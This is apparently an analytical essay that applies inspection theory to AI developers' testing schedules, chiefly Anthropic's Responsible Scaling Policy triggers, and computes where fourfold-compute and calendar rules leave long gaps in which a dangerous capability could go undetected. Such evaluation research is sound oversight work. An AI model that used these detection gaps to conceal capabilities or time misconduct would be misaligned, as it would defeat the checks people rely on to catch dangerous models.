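AI developers have published rules for when they test their models. When they give a reason for an interval, it is practical, such as leaving staff enough time to test properly. With inspection theory, one can work backwards from an interval to the costs that would justify it. One well-known rule requires a test at every fourfold rise in effective compute, so in a steady training run no test happens between the one-quarter point and the end. That gap risks large losses unless most of the danger comes early in the run. The rule works better for its original purpose, deciding when a new model differs enough from the last one to need testing.

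### Anthropic's rules from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's rules are the easiest to trace because its policy logs changes and gives some of the reasons for them. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, came out in September (Anthropic, 2023). Anthropic committed to look for warning signs during training and to pause before a model's abilities outgrew the security around it. It would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even partway through a run, and also every three months. The tests were supposed to include a buffer, giving warning while a model still needed at least a sixfold increase in effective compute to reach the threshold.

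The three-month limit lasted about a year. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that its latest round of tests had finished three days late because teams had spent longer on elicitation. Even so, some of the tests lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. Anthropic extended the limit to six months, saying the three-month cycle had forced teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing and better methods. It also dropped the sixfold buffer because it could not confidently predict, with its existing techniques, how far a model was from a threshold.

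The revised procedure in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) began with a preliminary assessment. A model then needed comprehensive testing if it had reached four times the effective compute of the last comprehensively tested model, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. The company counted those improvements in calendar time because it had no better measure. It aimed to finish the tests and reach a decision within about a month of a model meeting either condition. If a model was just below a threshold, the official responsible for the policy could limit further training to less than a fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were in place.

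Effective compute in this version measured performance. Anthropic planned to score a pretrained model on relevant subjects, such as coding and science, and compare the result with the usual trend. A fourfold rise in effective compute meant the improvement normally expected from four times the training compute. Unusually fast progress on those subjects would therefore bring the next test forward, which makes the trigger a simple kind of condition-based inspection.

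Anthropic has since dropped that trigger. It rewrote its policy in February 2026, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, mentions the fourfold rule only in its log of past changes. Version 3.4 was still the newest on Anthropic's list on December 2, 2026. The company now publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering all its publicly released models and some internal ones. The information in a report can be up to 30 days old at publication, so if reports are six months apart, the latest public one can be seven months out of date just before the next appears.

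Anthropic must produce a separate analysis between reports in two cases. The first is when it publicly releases a model that is significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public. The second is when it determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier models. It must then publish an analysis within 30 days.

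These are deadlines for publishing, and the company may test much more often. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), itself an extra report outside the regular cycle, states that the company also publishes a system card with each model release. But the 30-day period starts when the company reaches its determination, and the rule doesn't limit how long a crossing could go unnoticed before that.

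One of the current thresholds would also be hard to detect by testing a checkpoint. Anthropic considers it crossed if its models could replace all of its research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress reaches double its previous rate for reasons that probably include automated research. The second condition describes a trend across models, which a developer has to watch over months or forecast, so more frequent tests within one run would add little.

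### Checks at decisions and waiting periods

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a law for the whole American industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Its five elements include compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors. According to the extracts in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), companies would assess risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. This ties assessments to decisions that a bad result could change. However, both assessments would fall outside the training run, so the rule would not help find a crossing partway through it.

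The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. During that time, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait itself.

If the harm comes only from using the model for AI research, late detection causes no loss during a waiting period, and any test that finishes before the wait ends catches the crossing in time. A comprehensive evaluation that takes a month would fit into 60 days but not into 14. The shorter wait would be enough for a quick test, or for a thorough one that began before training ended. Neither wait would protect against theft of the parameters, or against accidents while staff use the model for other work.

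Amodei also described a delay that deals with some of those accidents. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as writing that the company had limited the internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Restricting use lowers the delay cost while the developer waits for results. It seems a good option whenever tests are slow, since it doesn't require the developer to stop training.

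The same essay announced a six-week delay to the company's next pretraining run. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's explanation that it wanted better security and alignment before it trained the next generation. No incident had prompted the delay. In maintenance terms, this resembles replacing a part on schedule, regardless of what the inspection finds.

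Besides allowing time for testing, a waiting period can serve to slow AI progress. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement in the models, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. Keeping the 14-day wait throughout the same period would postpone it by about two weeks. These are medians of very wide distributions. Someone who values the slowdown for its own sake could reasonably choose a much longer wait than the tests need, and Lifland does recommend a longer one.

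### What the spacing implies about costs

Other developers initially chose different intervals between evaluations. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for evaluations at every twofold increase in effective compute. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for evaluations at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Both companies' later frameworks use forms of two-stage testing.

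The square-root rule can turn each spacing into an implied cost. Suppose the hazard of a crossing is a constant λ per doubling of effective compute, and T is the interval in doublings. Solving the rule for the costs gives

c1/c2 = λT²/2

Here c2 is the cost of leaving a crossing undetected for one doubling, so the ratio is also in doublings. A twofold spacing is one doubling, a fourfold spacing is two, and a sixfold spacing is about 2.58.

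Converting the ratio to days requires the doubling time. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that the compute used to train leading models had grown 4.2-fold per year between 2018 and 2024, and that better algorithms had added another factor of 2.8 per year. Together these make a factor of about 11.8 per year, or one doubling every 103 days. The last column of the table uses this rate and assumes a purely illustrative hazard of 10% per doubling.

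| Spacing | Implied c1/c2 | One evaluation costs as much as |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 0.5λ | 5 days of undetected crossing |
| Fourfold | 2λ | 21 days |
| Sixfold | 3.3λ | 34 days |

This is an inference from the intervals. The companies have not described any such reasoning and may have picked round numbers that seemed manageable. Still, with the same hazard, the sixfold spacing makes sense only if an evaluation costs nearly seven times as much, relative to a day of undetected crossing, as the twofold spacing implies.

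Readers can infer less about a developer's beliefs from an interval than the table might suggest. A fourfold spacing is optimal whenever λ × c2 equals half the cost of an evaluation, so the developer might believe that a crossing is likely but does little harm, or that it is unlikely but very harmful. The calculation also assumes perfect tests. If each test independently has a 50% chance of missing a crossing, the implied cost ratio is three times as high, because a developer with such a poor test should test more often.

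The same calculation applies to Anthropic's move from three months to six. At a constant hazard per day, doubling the interval quadruples the implied c1/c2, so if the chance of detection stayed the same, the new tests would have to cost four times as much as the old ones to justify the change. But Anthropic's stated aim was to improve the tests, and better tests also justify a longer interval. If more time for elicitation raised the chance of finding a crossing from 50% to 90%, the tests would need to cost only about 1.6 times as much for six months to be as well chosen as three months had been. The total expected cost would then fall by about 18%. The company's reason is therefore sound in principle, but it has published no detection rates that would show whether the better tests were worth the longer interval.

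### Which trigger comes first

When a rule has both a compute trigger and a calendar trigger, the growth rate determines which comes first. At 11.8-fold per year, effective compute grows only about 1.9-fold in three months, so the 2023 rule's three-month limit would usually have required a test well before the fourfold trigger. A fourfold rise takes almost seven months at that rate, so the six-month limit adopted in 2024 would come slightly earlier. A developer whose effective compute grew somewhat faster would reach the fourfold trigger first.

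These figures describe progress from one model to the next, averaged over years. Within a single large run, the triggers behave quite differently.

A growth rate also lets us express the sixfold buffer as time. After a fourfold gap, a factor of 1.5 remains, which is about two months at the average rate, or twice as long as Anthropic later allowed for a comprehensive assessment. The design looks sensible, but it depends on knowing how capable a model would become with six times the compute.

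When Anthropic gave up the buffer, it judged the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale at the time, but it warned that precise predictions might become necessary later. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists possible sudden changes in relevant capabilities with scale as one of its limitations. The experiments on training checkpoints support that concern, at least for simple tasks, and a fixed buffer gives little protection against sudden changes.

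### Fourfold marks within one run

This example assumes a run that uses compute at a steady rate, with unchanged algorithms and performance that follows the usual trend. If the last test is at the end of the run and the tests are spaced at fourfold increases in compute, the earlier ones fall at 6.25% and 25% of the run's compute. In a 100-day run, the tests are on days 6, 25 and 100. The mark before these, at 1.6%, comes too early to matter much.

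A crossing on day 26 could therefore go undetected for 74 days. The calendar trigger doesn't help in a run of this length, because the last two marks are 75 days apart, which is less than three months. The three-month limit adds a test between those marks only if the run is longer than about 120 days, and the six-month limit adds one only if it is longer than about 240 days. In a 180-day run, for example, the change in 2024 therefore removed the only test that the rules would have required between day 45 and the end.

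In practice, developers count the marks forward from the last model they tested, not back from the end of the run. If a new model finishes with 12 times the effective compute of the last one, it passes one fourfold mark, a third of the way through training, and if it finishes with less than four times as much, it passes none. Three marks in one run would require a very large step between models, so the comparison below somewhat favors the fourfold rule.

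### The schedules compared

The comparison uses the 100-day run from the earlier examples. Tests are perfect and instantaneous, testing stops once it finds a crossing, and every schedule includes a test on day 100. The loss includes both the tests and the delay, measured in units of one day of undetected crossing.

Three hazards are worth comparing:

- a constant 1% per day
- Nakagawa's rising hazard, which grows in proportion to time
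- a constant hazard per doubling of compute, with a 16% chance of a crossing in each doubling after day 1

The chance of a crossing during the run is 63%, 54% and 68% respectively, so the three differ mainly in when a crossing is most likely. The table shows the results for a test weighted the same as two days of undetected crossing and for one weighted the same as ten.

| Cost of one test | Schedule | Constant per day | Rising | Constant per doubling |
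|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | Final test only | 38.8 | 23.0 | 60.2 |
| 2 days | Fourfold marks | 24.5 | 23.3 | 14.0 |
| 2 days | Best even spacing | 13.5 | 13.3 | 13.0 |
| 10 days | Final test only | 46.8 | 31.0 | 68.2 |
| 10 days | Fourfold marks | 46.2 | 46.9 | 30.6 |
| 10 days | Best even spacing | 33.2 | 30.3 | 33.9 |

With the cheaper test, the best even spacing is 20 days for the constant daily hazard, 25 days for the rising hazard and 12.5 days for the constant hazard per doubling. With the more expensive test, it is 50 days for the first two hazards and 25 days for the third.

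The fourfold marks do worst when the hazard rises. With the cheaper test, they cost slightly more than a single test at the end, because there is less than a 5% chance of a crossing by day 25. The two early tests add 3.9 to the expected cost of testing and save only 3.7 in delay. With the more expensive test, the marks cost half as much again as the single final test. Evenly spaced tests do much better than either schedule when tests are cheap. When tests are expensive, they barely improve on the single final test. (The best four-test plan, with its uneven dates, costs 12.2 for the cheaper test.)

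If the daily hazard is constant, testing at the fourfold marks costs about 80% more than testing at even intervals when both use the cheaper test. With the more expensive test, the fourfold schedule is hardly better than a single test at the end.

Only the third hazard suits the fourfold rule. Under this hazard, most of the danger comes early, when compute is doubling every few days, and the early marks catch many of the crossings. The fourfold schedule is almost as good as the best even spacing for the cheaper test and about 10% better for the more expensive one. Whether the rule works well within a run therefore depends mainly on whether dangerous abilities tend to appear at a constant rate per doubling. The experiments on training checkpoints don't settle this, since some abilities appeared very early and others only after a change in the training data. A fourfold rule could easily miss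 such a change, because new data late in a run can greatly alter a model's abilities while adding little compute.

### What an evaluation costs

The comparison depends on c1, for which public figures are scarce, though they are better for time than for money. Anthropic allowed about a month for comprehensive testing and the decision that followed. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that fuller tests take no more than a couple of weeks.

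A month is long compared with the optimal intervals calculated from the theory. A developer that began a month-long evaluation every 20 days would always have one or two in progress, and would need separate teams to run them. Even at three-month intervals, a team would spend a third of the year on formal evaluations. This helps explain why Anthropic's staff found the three-month cycle a strain.

If each result arrives 30 days after the checkpoint and the harm continues in the meantime, the delay adds about 19 to the cost of every schedule at the constant daily hazard, and about 16 at the rising one. Switching from fourfold marks to even spacing saves only 10 or 11 with the cheaper test. A developer whose evaluations take a month would therefore gain more from getting results within a few days than from perfecting the dates, provided the faster test were as sensitive.

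Reviewing micro1's interviewing agent costs roughly $3,600 per fortnightly batch, or about $19 per recorded interview. Expert work on dangerous capabilities probably costs much more, because specialists in biological weapons or computer security presumably charge far more than people who judge job interviews, and their tests take longer.

Another clue is the amount of effort that a test was meant to imitate. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, a model counted as dangerous if elicitation costing less than 1% of its total training cost could bring out the ability. In a 100-day run, a test that used the full allowance would cost about as much as one day of training, before any payments to staff and outside experts. Five such tests would add 5% to the compute bill.

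As a rough illustration, if the run in the example cost $100 million, an evaluation at the 1% level would cost $1 million. If that equals the cost of two days of undetected crossing, each day costs $500,000. The same policy defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For $200 billion in damage, the daily figure is right only if an undetected crossing carries a 1 in 400,000 chance of catastrophe each day.

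A developer might well think the chance is higher. At 1 in 10,000 per day, each day that a crossing went undetected would cost $20 million, and the square-root rule would give a test interval of about three days at a hazard of 1% per day. No team could run month-long evaluations that often, so the developer would have to rely on fast automated tests or restrict use of the model in the meantime.

The hazard and the delay cost remain guesses in these calculations, and either could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred. A developer can measure c1 from its own accounts and knows how long its tests take. It can also estimate sensitivity to some extent, for example by checking how often a test detects abilities deliberately trained into a model.

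### The case for simple triggers

The poor results for fourfold marks are partly unfair to the rule, which was designed mainly to decide whether a new model needs comprehensive testing. In version 2.2, the preliminary assessment checked whether a model was notably more capable than the last one tested comprehensively. A rule like this saves a developer that produces several similar models in a year from repeating a month of work for each small update. Fourfold steps between successive models also come at roughly even intervals, which suits a constant hazard.

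Simple triggers are also easier to enforce. Anthropic could report that it had missed its deadline by three days because the deadline was a date. If the rule had been to test whenever the expected cost of waiting exceeded the cost of a test, the company could have adjusted its estimates until no test was overdue, perhaps without noticing. This is a serious weakness of any schedule that depends on the developer's own estimates. The current rule for internal models partly shares this weakness, because it depends on when the company judges a model to be significantly riskier.

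Compute triggers are harder to check than dates. An outsider with access to the records can verify raw compute, but effective compute depends on the choice of test subjects, the baseline and the trend. Anthropic called the measurement of effective compute an open research question and kept the option of replacing the metric. Under version 2.2, a developer could also have stopped just short of the trigger, at 3.9 times the effective compute of the last tested model, and needed no further testing unless six months had passed or the responsible official required it.

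A simple rule can still cover the later part of a run. Suppose the developer in the 100-day example kept the tests on days 25 and 100 but moved the day 6 test to day 60. With the cheaper test, the expected cost would fall from 24.5 to 15.7 at the constant daily hazard and from 23.3 to 14.9 at the rising one, but it would rise from 14.0 to 16.8 if the hazard were constant per doubling. That is a good trade for someone who doesn't know which hazard is right. An outsider could check this rule as easily as the fourfold one, as long as the developer declared the run's planned length in advance and added a test if it later extended the run.
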